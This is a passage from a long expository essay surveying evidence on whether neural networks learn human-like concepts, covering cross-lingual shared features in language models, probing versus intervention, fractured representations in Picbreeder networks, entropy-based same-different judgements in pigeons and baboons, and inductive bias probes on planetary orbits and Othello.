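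Frozen English layers might help with another language because they contain general routines for copying and matching, as layers trained on automata do. But those routines would not be enough to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, which was one of the tasks in these experiments. For that, the new embeddings have to give the frozen layers roughly the same input for the Spanish word "perro" as they received for "dog". This is possible because the two words occur in similar contexts. Even if this is only a match between two sets of statistics, they are not low-level statistics, because which words appear near "dog" depends a good deal on what dogs are like.

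Shortcuts can also transfer between languages, which is a harder problem. A model that learned to answer "contradiction" whenever it saw a negative word could do the same in Spanish, because it would have a shared feature for negation. Transfer between languages shows that a feature doesn't depend on particular words, but the feature may still be the wrong one for the task.

### Information that is present and information that is used

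To identify the shared features, researchers have to look inside the model. One method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's internal activity. If a probe can predict from one layer whether a sentence has a plural subject, that layer contains the information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing the activity, then check whether the model's output changes accordingly.

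Probing and intervention can give very different results. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) examined language models that infer a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. A probe could identify the task perfectly from the activity at a single position in the text. But when the researchers changed the activity at one position to match another task, the model never switched to that task. It switched only when they changed nearly all the relevant positions together. Corrupting any one example also did no harm, so the model evidently kept several copies of the information. A failed intervention at one position therefore doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information a probe finds there.

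Models can also share information that has little effect on their answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* transferred probes between language models to predict whether answers would be correct. The probes were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. This small advantage appeared in 78 of 91 pairs of models. But intervening on the shared information changed only 5.5 percent of answers on average, even on problems that most of the models could solve. A probe that transfers is therefore weak evidence that the models reason with the same concept.

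### Grammatical features in many languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used both methods in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90 percent English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages. They split the activity of each model's middle layer into candidate features using a sparse autoencoder, a form of dictionary learning.

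They then trained a separate probe for each grammatical property, such as number, gender or tense, in each language, and picked out the 32 features that most influenced each probe. For some properties, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was similar in both models, so a model doesn't need training data balanced across languages to develop shared features.

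When Brinkmann's team switched off every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the average accuracy of the probes on Llama fell to 61 percent, close to chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64 percent. This shows only that the probes used the features; Llama itself might have been using something else.

In a translation experiment, researchers held one feature in Llama at a multiple of its normal maximum while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the grammar of the translation, for example from present to past tense, and rarely affected other grammatical properties. The same feature worked in several languages. But for some properties, changing one feature was often not enough, and features with a strong effect on a probe did not always have a strong effect on the text. The researchers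 also had to tune the strength for each property and language, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense.

Brinkmann and colleagues warn that languages don't always have the same grammatical concepts. Finnish has many more cases than German, and a noun can be masculine in one language and feminine in another. A feature for masculine gender may therefore be general across languages without matching any one category that speakers use.

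*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) used intervention from the start to find the shared part of the model. Its method, distributed alignment search, looks for a subspace that controls a particular choice. For example, "The parent near the cars" should be followed by "was", and "The parents near the cars" by "were". The search looks for a subspace whose activity, when copied from the second phrase into the first, makes the model prefer "were". With enough freedom, such a search could find a subspace that works only for the sentences it was trained on.

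The researchers guarded against this by finding a subspace in one language and testing it in others. Intervening on that subspace shifted the models' choices in the other languages significantly more than control interventions did, in every model and for every grammatical construction they tested. It also worked with words that the search had not used. This is better evidence than a transferred probe, because the intervention changed what the models did in languages not used to find the subspace.

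Similar sharing occurs within one language. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment on sentences in which a word near the beginning fills a gap later on, as "what" fills the gap after "sell" in "What did the baker sell?" The language model Pythia-6.9B used a partly shared representation for seven such constructions, since activity copied from one construction could take effect in another. The effect was stronger when the subjects of the two sentences were both living or both nonliving, so the model had not completely separated the grammar from the subject matter.

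### Meanings shared between languages

Grammar is a limited test, because a model can handle plurals correctly without any concept of a parent or a car. Researchers have also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, gives the opposite of "small" when prompted in English, French and Chinese. The parts of the computation that appeared to be shared contained 27 features, 20 of which were active for all three prompts. But only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three languages.

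The interventions were more informative. The researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt it was answering. When they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. They could also change the language of the answer separately. Shared word frequencies or sentence structure would not explain why features for heat taken from an English prompt make a model produce the Chinese word for "cold".

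In these interventions, the synonym features took effect only at about four times their activity in a normal prompt, and the researchers set them to six times that normal activity. The model may therefore have had other ways of representing the task that the substituted features had to outweigh.

The researchers also compared which features were active on paragraphs and their translations. Features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers overlapped much more. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between English and Chinese, which use different scripts. The shared features still tended to have stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found the same division between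 shared inner layers and language-specific later ones, and changed a model's output language by intervening on a small set of features.

This is some of the best evidence for step 3, because the features apply across very different words and affect behaviour in the way their labels suggest. The evidence is less useful for step 4, because a feature could work in three languages and still not match how people classify unusual cases of "hot" or "small".

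### Parts reused across tasks and kept through fine-tuning

Models also use some of the same parts for different tasks in one language. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick, 2024) compared a model's circuits for two tasks, where a circuit is the set of components that produce the answer. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". In the other, it read a list of coloured objects and had to give the colour of one. The two circuits shared about 78 percent of their attention heads.

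GPT-2 Medium did much worse on the colour task than on the name task. When the researchers made four attention heads behave in the colour task as they did in the name task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6 to 93.7 percent. The shared heads can therefore do the same job in both tasks. But that job is to select one item from a list and suppress the others, which is a general computational routine and involves no concept of a person or a colour.

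In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Nikhil Prakash and colleagues gave language models descriptions of which object was in which box, then asked about one box. Versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on further data, including arithmetic, did this better than the original but relied mainly on the same circuit. By copying activity from one model into another, they traced most of the improvement to better handling of information about the correct object's position in the text.

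This is more direct evidence for reuse than the weight comparisons in image networks, where a layer could stay the same because the task didn't need it. Here, the researchers showed that the surviving circuit produced the answers. The circuit was again a routine, since it tracks a position in a text and works equally well for apples and passports.

### The case against concepts in single units

Freiesleben accepts that networks may learn human concepts but rejects the popular idea that each concept has its own neuron or filter. Much of the evidence for that idea came from network dissection, a method that David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. They took pictures in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials, and compared each outline with the region where a given filter was most active. The score was

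overlap = area in both regions / area in either region

Bau and colleagues counted a filter as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04. If the outline and the active region each cover 100 squares of a grid, they need to share only eight squares to pass, because eight of the 192 squares covered in total is about 0.042. The best examples scored about 0.3. Even in the network that did best, about a quarter of the concepts matched any filter, and as many as 37 filters matched "airplane".

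Freiesleben also asks whether networks depend on individual units to apply concepts. In a follow-up experiment, removing individual units reduced accuracy on the affected class by about 8 percent on average, and by 50 percent in one case. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos trained networks with a penalty on units that responded selectively to one class, and this sometimes improved performance. If concepts had to occupy single units, the penalty should have seriously reduced performance.

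These results are convincing evidence against single neurons and filters representing concepts, but not against directions or subspaces doing so, and the language experiments used directions and subspaces. Freiesleben's own evidence that networks use human concepts also comes from directions. In the method he cites, researchers train a probe to separate pictures that show a concept from pictures that don't, then move the network's activity along the direction the probe finds. If the predictions change, the concept influences them. One image classifier turned out to rely on red, among other colours, to recognize fire engines.

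Removing one unit is also a strict test when a network keeps several copies of the same information. A network with 37 airplane filters could still recognize airplanes well after losing one of them, just as the language models did not need any particular example in the prompt. Freiesleben's criteria would still require that removing the whole group destroy the ability, and he doubts that removing it would do so.

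A layer has far more directions than neurons, so a researcher who searches the directions is more likely to find one that fits a human label by luck. The directions also may not be independent. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) points out that features in language models often lie close together, so changing one alters the influence of others. Brinkmann's team found that the features for masculine gender and singular number overlapped by 40.6 percent, compared with an average of 13.9 percent for pairs of grammatical values. They attribute this to words such as the French "il", which expresses both.

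### Two networks that draw the same skull

All of this assumes that a model which behaves as if it had a concept has a single representation of it, possibly spread over many neurons. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that such a model may have many disconnected representations instead.

Their main example is a pair of very small networks that each draw one picture of a skull. The input is a pixel's position, given as its two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and the output is the pixel's colour. Running the network once for every pixel produces the picture. This setup is useful because every neuron also has one value for each pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture too.

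The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked from 15 at a time. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks that generated the chosen images to make the next generation. Kumar's team built the second network by rearranging the first one's structure into ordinary layers and giving it random weights. They then trained it to reproduce the skull, which it did almost perfectly.

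The networks looked completely different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the outline of the skull, the eyes and the mouth. The trained network's neurons showed irregular patches, with no symmetry until the output. When the researchers varied one weight at a time, one weight in the Picbreeder network opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. Every weight they varied in the trained network distorted the skull in a meaningless way.

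Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one regularity in several unconnected pieces, as if the two halves of the skull were unrelated, and entangled because properties that should be independent affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent properties separate. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed goal tends to produce the fractured kind, perhaps even in the largest models.

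The trained network might contain the same features in rotated form, which would look messy but be equivalent. To check this, the researchers also changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the features are divided up. The Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained one did not.

A better objection is that nothing in the trained network's task favoured learning symmetry. It was trained on every pixel of one picture, so a list of special cases worked as well as a general rule. A network trained on thousands of faces would benefit from representing symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more examples might unify the representation, and suggest testing this by training on two, four or eight skulls. The Picbreeder network also had ancestors that were symmetric long before any of them looked like a skull, and people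 had chosen those ancestors, probably in part because people like symmetry. The experiment shows that networks with identical behaviour can have very different internal structures, but not which structure is typical of large models.

### Later experiments on fractured representations

Several groups have since tried to find out what causes this difference. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the breeding experiment with an AI model choosing the pictures, and the resulting skull was cruder. After most changes to the network's weights, the picture still resembled a skull, but no single weight neatly controlled the eyes or mouth. Not having a fixed target seems to have prevented some of the fracture, while the neat separation of parts may have depended on human choices.

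Gradient descent, which produced the second skull, can do better than that skull suggests. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the connections of a Picbreeder network, randomized their weights and retrained it, and some symmetric features emerged. They got a similar result by repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others, which reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343. This pruning worked well only when the network had a suitable number of layers for the picture.

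To score a network, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and had a vision-language model judge whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks pruned to the same size by three standard methods scored zero. The measure is imperfect because a weight with no effect on the picture would pass. The team didn't test transformers, so these results don't show how easily a language model could reach such a solution.

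If fractured representations matter for transfer, they should make a network harder to adapt. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this by fine-tuning networks on part of a pattern and measuring the damage to the rest. Their simplest pattern is the V-shaped graph of |x|. A unified network can compute it as

f(x) = k × (max(0, x) + max(0, −x))

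with k = 1. Suppose fine-tuning uses only positive values of x and asks for a slope of 1.2. Changing k to 1.2 is enough, and the left side of the V becomes steeper as well. Fine-tuning back to a slope of 1 restores both sides. A network with an independent weight for each side would have missed the symmetry, but it would not forget anything, since training on the right would leave the left alone. The damage occurs when neurons affect both sides in unrelated ways, so that each adjustment on the right disturbs the left.

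Over repeated cycles of such fine-tuning, the unified networks forgot substantially less than networks trained from random weights. Picbreeder networks also forgot substantially less than trained copies. Training new networks to imitate the unified ones internally also reduced forgetting, which suggests that the representation was responsible. But Lehman and Stanley chose changes that suited the unified networks. When the new slope was too far from the old one, even these networks lost their symmetry.

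Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, proposed a way to encourage unified representations during ordinary training. They add a small second network that tries to compress and reconstruct the main network's internal activity, and they penalize the main network when the reconstruction is poor:

total loss = task error + λ × reconstruction error

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Irregular activity is hard to compress, so the penalty discourages it in the main network. In networks trained to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, the neurons' patterns became visibly more regular.

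They also trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. Transformers often memorize the training examples in this task long before they can solve new ones. In one run with an ordinary penalty on large weights, the model fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve new ones. With the added network, the median run solved new examples in about one-twelfth as many steps as with the ordinary penalty alone. Regular internal activity therefore seems to accompany learning a general rule, at least where an exact rule exists. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who helped propose the original hypothesis, also co-authored this study, so independent replications would be valuable.

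### Are large models fractured?

The evidence from large models is indirect. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. They infer that it used different procedures for stationery and animals. GPT-4 did not make the mistake. It could have learned a single procedure for both, or only enough separate cases to cover both.

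They also cite a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Closer analysis showed that it kept track of the board using a large collection of rules for particular squares and situations, so this tracking may not show a grasp of the game's rules. Similarly, when Claude adds 36 and 59, one part of the model estimates that the sum is near 92 while another computes that it ends in 5. No single procedure in the model corresponds to the method taught in schools.

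But the same research on Claude also found that the model reuses features. The feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 became active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the end of an observation. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959, where it helped to predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998. Because Claude uses the feature in such different contexts, the feature is plausibly a concept, but not a very human-like one, since a person would not divide addition into such pieces.

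Transfer between languages is a natural test of the hypothesis in large models, although researchers who study it rarely describe it that way. A completely fractured model would have a separate representation of "hot" for each language, and English features would do nothing useful in a Chinese prompt. The substitution experiments rule out that extreme but not partial fracture, and only 10 of the 27 features in the "small" example were influential in all three languages. A researcher who finds a feature for a concept may therefore have found only one piece of it, and an intervention on that feature could work on familiar sentences but fail where the model uses another piece.

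## Tests in which a concept and a shortcut give different answers

Researchers can also test for a concept without examining a network's internal activity. They choose cases in which a learner that has the concept would answer differently from one that relies on a shortcut. Psychologists developed this method with people and animals, and found that a learner can do well on new examples without having the concept the experimenter had in mind.

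### From common elements to abstract concepts

Schools once taught Latin and mathematics partly to strengthen general faculties such as memory and reasoning. In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested whether practice at one task improves performance on another. They asked people to estimate the areas of rectangles and told them the true area after each guess. After one or two thousand guesses, people had become better at judging rectangles, but most had improved less with other shapes. Skill could differ even between neighbouring sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres and 3.1 for areas of 42. That gap could be luck, since there were only ten guesses per size, but in four of the six series they analysed, large gaps were too common to be due to chance.

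Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only where the two have identical elements. An element could be a particular memory, such as how big a 49-square-centimetre rectangle looks, or a habit, such as adding a little to every guess after learning that one's guesses tend to be low. The habit would help with triangles too. On this view, transfer shows that two tasks have something in common, but the experimenter still has to find out what it is.

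Later psychologists used transfer to look for abstract concepts in animals. In *Stimulus Control in Complex Visual Arrays*, Young and Wasserman distinguish these from perceptual categories, whose members look alike. A pigeon can group birds together because birds look more like one another than like chairs. But a row of identical keys looks nothing like a row of identical shoes, so a learner that classifies both as "same" must be responding to a relation between the items. Success with items the animal had never seen therefore seemed good evidence that it had the concept.

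The first results with pigeons were weak. In a 1983 experiment, pigeons pecked one key if two pictures matched and another if they did not. After nearly 20,000 trials with 210 pictures, they were right more than 80 percent of the time on familiar pictures but only 62 percent on unfamiliar ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Monkeys in the same study transferred almost perfectly, and the experimenters suggested that pigeons might be unable to learn the concept of matching.

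Pigeons did much better when each display contained 16 computer icons, either all identical or all different. *Simultaneous Same-Different Discrimination*, also by Young and Wasserman, reports that four pigeons reached 93 percent accuracy after 4,800 trials, and 79 percent with icons they had never seen. If the experimenters had stopped there, they could reasonably have concluded that the birds had learned the concepts of same and different.

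### The entropy account

It is odd for a learner to have the concept of sameness when it sees sixteen items and lack it when it sees two. Young and Wasserman suspected that the pigeons were responding to how varied a display was. They measured variety by entropy, a quantity from information theory:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the first kind of icon's share of the display, p₂ is the second kind's share, and so on. With 16 identical icons, the only share is 1, and log₂ 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0 bits. With 16 different icons, each share is 1/16, and log₂ (1/16) is −4, so the entropy is 16 × (1/16) × 4, or 4 bits. With two different icons, each share is 1/2, and the entropy is only 1 bit.

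Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck one button for 16 identical icons, which have an entropy of 0 bits, and another for 16 different icons, which have an entropy of 4 bits. The pigeon could be using the concepts "same" and "different" or a rule based on entropy. Both give the same answers on every display of 16 identical or 16 different icons, even when the icons are new. They give different answers for a display of two different icons, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The concept gives "different", while the entropy rule gives "same" because 1 bit is closer to 0 than to 4.

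| Display | Entropy | Answer from the concept | Answer from entropy | Pigeons' usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 identical icons | 0 bits | same | same | same |
| 16 different icons | 4 bits | different | different | different |
| 2 identical icons | 0 bits | same | same | same |
| 2 different icons | 1 bit | different | same | same |

*An Information-Theoretic Account of Same-Different Discrimination* reports that pigeons trained on displays of 16 icons continued to call identical icons "same", however few there were. But as the number of different icons fell, the birds became more likely to call them "same" too, and they did so consistently when only two remained. The entropy account also explains why pigeons found it hard to learn from pairs, since "same" and "different" displays differ by only 1 bit of entropy with two icons, compared with 4 bits with 16.

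Mixed displays helped to rule out simpler explanations, such as that the birds were counting the kinds of icon. These displays always had four kinds, but the experimenters varied how often each appeared. A display with 13 copies of one icon and one each of three others has an entropy of about 1 bit, while a display with four copies of each has 2 bits. The pigeons were more likely to call the evenly divided display "different". Over three experiments, entropy accounted for 85 percent of the variation in their answers between types of display, compared with 70 percent for the number of kinds.

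Low-level statistics did not explain the results either. Sixteen copies of one icon in a grid form a regular pattern, which a bird might recognize without comparing icons. When Young and Wasserman shifted every icon by a small random distance, the two types of display became nearly equal in regularity, and the pigeons did just as well.

The pigeons had therefore learned something general that applied to icons that looked nothing like those in training. It is arguably a concept of variety, which would satisfy step 3. But it fails step 4 because it groups two different icons with sixteen identical ones, which few people would do. Wasserman and Young, in *Mechanisms of same–different conceptualization*, conclude more generously that entropy underlies the concept of same and different in pigeons, baboons and people.

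### Baboons and people

People can use entropy, but most don't if a simpler distinction is available. In *Conclusions*, Young and Wasserman report giving people the same training as the pigeons and then showing them mixed displays. About 80 percent answered "different" whenever any icon differed from the rest. The other 20 percent gave graded answers that followed entropy, as all the pigeons had. When the experimenters trained people to tell slightly varied displays from highly varied ones, so that "all the same" was no longer a useful category, their answers followed entropy closely.

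*Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations* (Flemming, Thompson and Fagot, 2013) describes a test that separates matching by category (same or different) from matching by entropy. Eight baboons and eight people saw a sample of four shapes, then chose which of two other sets matched it, one with four identical shapes and one with four different shapes. These sets have entropies of 0 and 2 bits. A sample with three identical shapes and one odd one has 0.81 bits, which is closer to 0, so a learner using entropy should match it to the identical set. A sample with two pairs has 1 bit, halfway between the two sets, so such a learner should choose at random. Both species matched both samples to the "different" set more often than chance.

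The baboons' and people's answers were almost perfectly correlated, and both species hesitated over the same cases. When the odd shape came at one end of the sample, both chose at about chance. Yet Fagot, Wasserman and Young had found in an earlier experiment, reported in *Discriminating the Relation Between Relations*, that entropy might explain baboons' judgements. The animals' experience may explain the difference. The 2013 experiment included only the eight baboons that had passed a matching task with pairs of shapes. One species can therefore give either pattern of answers, and a single experiment may show only which strategy its training encouraged.

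Wright Lab's *Monkey & Pigeon Same/Different Abstract-Concept Learning* reports that monkeys and pigeons transfer better to new pictures as the number of training pictures grows, until they do as well with new pictures as with familiar ones. This is strong evidence that they aren't memorizing particular pictures. It is weaker evidence that they aren't using entropy, because if every display has two pictures, a matching pair always has 0 bits of entropy and a mismatched pair always has 1, so the entropy rule always gives the right answer.

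It is still an open question whether pigeons learn a same-different concept or a shortcut. Shimada, Ohkita and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulties in the Learning of Same-Different Discrimination Using Multiple-Item Displays in Pigeons*, showed pigeons two multiple-item displays in succession and rewarded them for correctly judging whether the displays matched. The pigeons had great difficulty, and the researchers suspect the birds attended to the variety within each display instead of comparing the two.

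### Same and different in neural networks

Neural networks at first did worse than pigeons at this task. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) tested convolutional networks on 23 visual puzzles and found that they did poorly on those that asked whether shapes were the same. A further experiment indicated that the networks had solved such tasks by memorizing their training pictures. According to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, other researchers cited these failures as evidence that networks of this type, which pass information only from input to output, could not learn the relation.

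That claim was too strong, since later convolutional networks did learn to judge new shapes of the kind they had trained on. In 2022, Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers tested what these networks had learned. According to the summary in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023), the networks usually answered correctly for pictures that resembled the training pictures, such as other closed outlines, but often failed when the same relation held between lines or arrows. They had learned a rule that depended on how the shapes looked.

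Suitable pretraining can produce much wider transfer. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) made four collections of pictures. Each picture showed two objects that were either identical or different. One collection used squiggles (random closed outlines), and the others used handwritten characters, shapes with colours and textures, and photographs of real things. They trained each network on one collection and tested it on all four, using objects it had not seen.

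Networks that started from random weights did no better than chance on new squiggles, even after training on thousands of squiggle pictures. A vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, a method that trains a network to match pictures with their captions, did best. The table gives its accuracy after fine-tuning on each collection.

| Fine-tuned on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
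|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

The network trained on photographs appears perfect when it is also tested on photographs. Two copies of a photograph match in colour and texture as well as in shape, so comparing colours works as a shortcut. Squiggles have no colour or texture to compare. A network that looked only for differences in colour would label every pair of squiggles "same" and be right half the time, and this network was also right half the time. Tartaglini and colleagues also found that vision transformers tend to compare colour and texture, and learn to compare shape only when the training pictures offer nothing else. A badly placed threshold between the two answers caused part of the drop in score, but not all of it.

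Fine-tuning on squiggles removed the shortcut, and the resulting rule worked on the other image collections. In all four collections, "same" meant identical in every pixel, a very narrow kind of sameness, so the researchers also tested realistic images of three-dimensional objects. Networks scored up to 90 percent on these without further training. One of the five training runs on squiggles transferred much less well, so the result is not completely dependable. The tests also used only pairs, so they don't show how the network would classify three matching objects and an odd one.

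Networks can also learn the relation without CLIP. Other teams have built networks whose structure helps them compare objects, though these networks usually do worse on other visual tasks. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports success with meta-learning, in which a network trains on many related tasks so that it can learn new ones more easily. The early failures were therefore due more to the training than to any fixed limit of the networks.

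### Measuring what a network generalizes by

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed the inductive bias probe, which tests for a whole system of concepts rather than a single distinction such as same versus different. They fine-tune a network on a few examples of a new task and examine how it generalizes from them, whereas the probes in the previous section are used to find information in a network's internal activity.

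The experimenter first specifies a world model, a rule that assigns a state to each input. In one example, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and can step left, step right or stay put. The input is a list of moves, and the state is the walker's position after those moves. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" are different inputs, but both put the walker at position 2.

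The experimenter then gives every state a random answer, 0 or 1, fine-tunes the network on 100 examples, and records its predictions for other inputs. Repeating this with 100 different sets of random answers makes it possible to calculate two measures:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

A network that has the concept of position should give the same answer for the two lists above, whatever that answer is, because they lead to the same place. It should also be able to give different answers for positions 2 and 3. Both measures are necessary because a network that always answered 1 would be perfectly consistent for lists that lead to the same place but would never distinguish between positions. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that an uninformative network scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

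The measures depend only on whether two states are equal, so it doesn't matter how the network represents them. This avoids a problem Neel Nanda and colleagues had when they used ordinary probes on a network trained on the board game Othello, where the results depended on how the researchers described the board.

On the five-position line, an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.782 for respecting state and 0.921 for distinguishing it. A transformer scored 0.483 and 0.677. Both always predicted a legal next move, so they scored the same on that ordinary measure of success.

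### From orbits to forces

The best-known of these experiments concerns planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions without explaining them. Isaac Newton then explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The law also applies to problems unrelated to predicting orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn something like Newton's law.

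Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet had not moved. In Newtonian mechanics, the next position depends on the system's state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. But when the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict simple functions of this state, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

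The researchers next fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself. For our own solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1 percent of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and made the test fairly easy by giving it two correct forces from every test system. Since the masses in a system don't change, the network only had to infer how the force varied with distance.

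To find out what rule the predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. One of the resulting formulas was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

This formula does not include distance. The search produced five different formulas for five samples of predictions, and none resembled Newton's law. The researchers then gave the true state to a very simple method, which predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. The search recovered Newton's law from the simple method's predictions in all five samples. This control shows that the examples were sufficient for a learner that generalized using the true state.

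Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because each sample was a different random selection of predictions from the same fine-tuned network, and when no short formula fits well, a small change in the data can change which one the search selects. The predictions might therefore follow one complicated rule that isn't Newton's. In either case, the network had learned to predict orbits without learning to generalize on the basis of force.

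### Legal moves in Othello

In the Othello experiment, the input was a list of moves and the state was the resulting arrangement of black and white pieces. After training on 20 million games, the transformer's top choice of next move was legal 99.9 percent of the time. The researchers then applied the probe, and separately trained the network on three new tasks that depend only on the board. The table compares the pretrained network with an otherwise identical transformer that had no pretraining.

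| Measure | No pretraining | Pretrained on games |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting state | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Distinguishing state | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Accuracy: which colour has more pieces | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Accuracy: which half of the board has more black pieces | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Accuracy: whether black has more pieces on the edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Pretraining failed to improve either probe score and greatly lowered one of them, yet it helped with all three new tasks. Someone who looked only at the three tasks would have taken them as a sign that the network had the concept of a board. (In the other four types of network, pretraining did improve the score for respecting state, but it always lowered the one for distinguishing state.)

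Vafa and colleagues found a likely explanation. The network was more likely to give the same answer for two different boards if they allowed exactly the same next moves than if their legal moves differed. When they fine-tuned a network to report the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the board it reported usually allowed the same moves as the real one. The network seems to have recovered only as much of the board as it needed to choose a move, as one would expect from Meng and colleagues' analysis, in which features can merge any two inputs that the training tasks never separate.

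The probe may also have been too demanding. It assigns each board a random answer, so two boards that differ in one square are as likely to have different answers as two that have nothing in common. A network that tends to give similar boards similar answers would score lower on distinguishing state, even though this tendency is a reasonable inductive bias for most real tasks and would help it predict which colour has more pieces. The low score is good evidence that the network doesn't treat every board as separate, but weaker evidence that it has no useful representation of the board.

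### When a network learns ellipses and when it learns forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with planets to the way the original experiment coded numbers. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate token with its own embedding. The embeddings started out random, so the network had to learn the layout of space from the data, including the fact that interval 3,500 lay next to interval 3,501.

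The network learned the layout only roughly. Liu and colleagues looked for the direction in the embeddings that best matched the true coordinate. The match had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud of points. A network that can't represent distance accurately will have trouble with a law that depends on distance squared. In smaller experiments on simple waves, using fewer intervals gave a much better layout. Doubling the number of intervals required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the layout equally good.

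Another solution is to give the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa's team had tried this and got worse predictions. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up as the network predicted each position from earlier ones, until planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to correct such errors, and it then predicted better than the version with intervals.

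But the improved network still encoded Kepler's ellipse more clearly than the force. When it could use the previous 100 positions, simple probes could read the size and shape of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the force. When Liu and colleagues limited it to the latest two positions, the pattern reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

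Two positions leave the network little choice. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's motion is approximately

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. With only two positions, the network can't fit an ellipse, so it needs the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions, it can fit the curve and continue it. The networks with long contexts also predicted distant positions more accurately, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. The more accurate networks therefore had the less Newtonian representation, so judging by accuracy alone would have been misleading about which concepts a network had.

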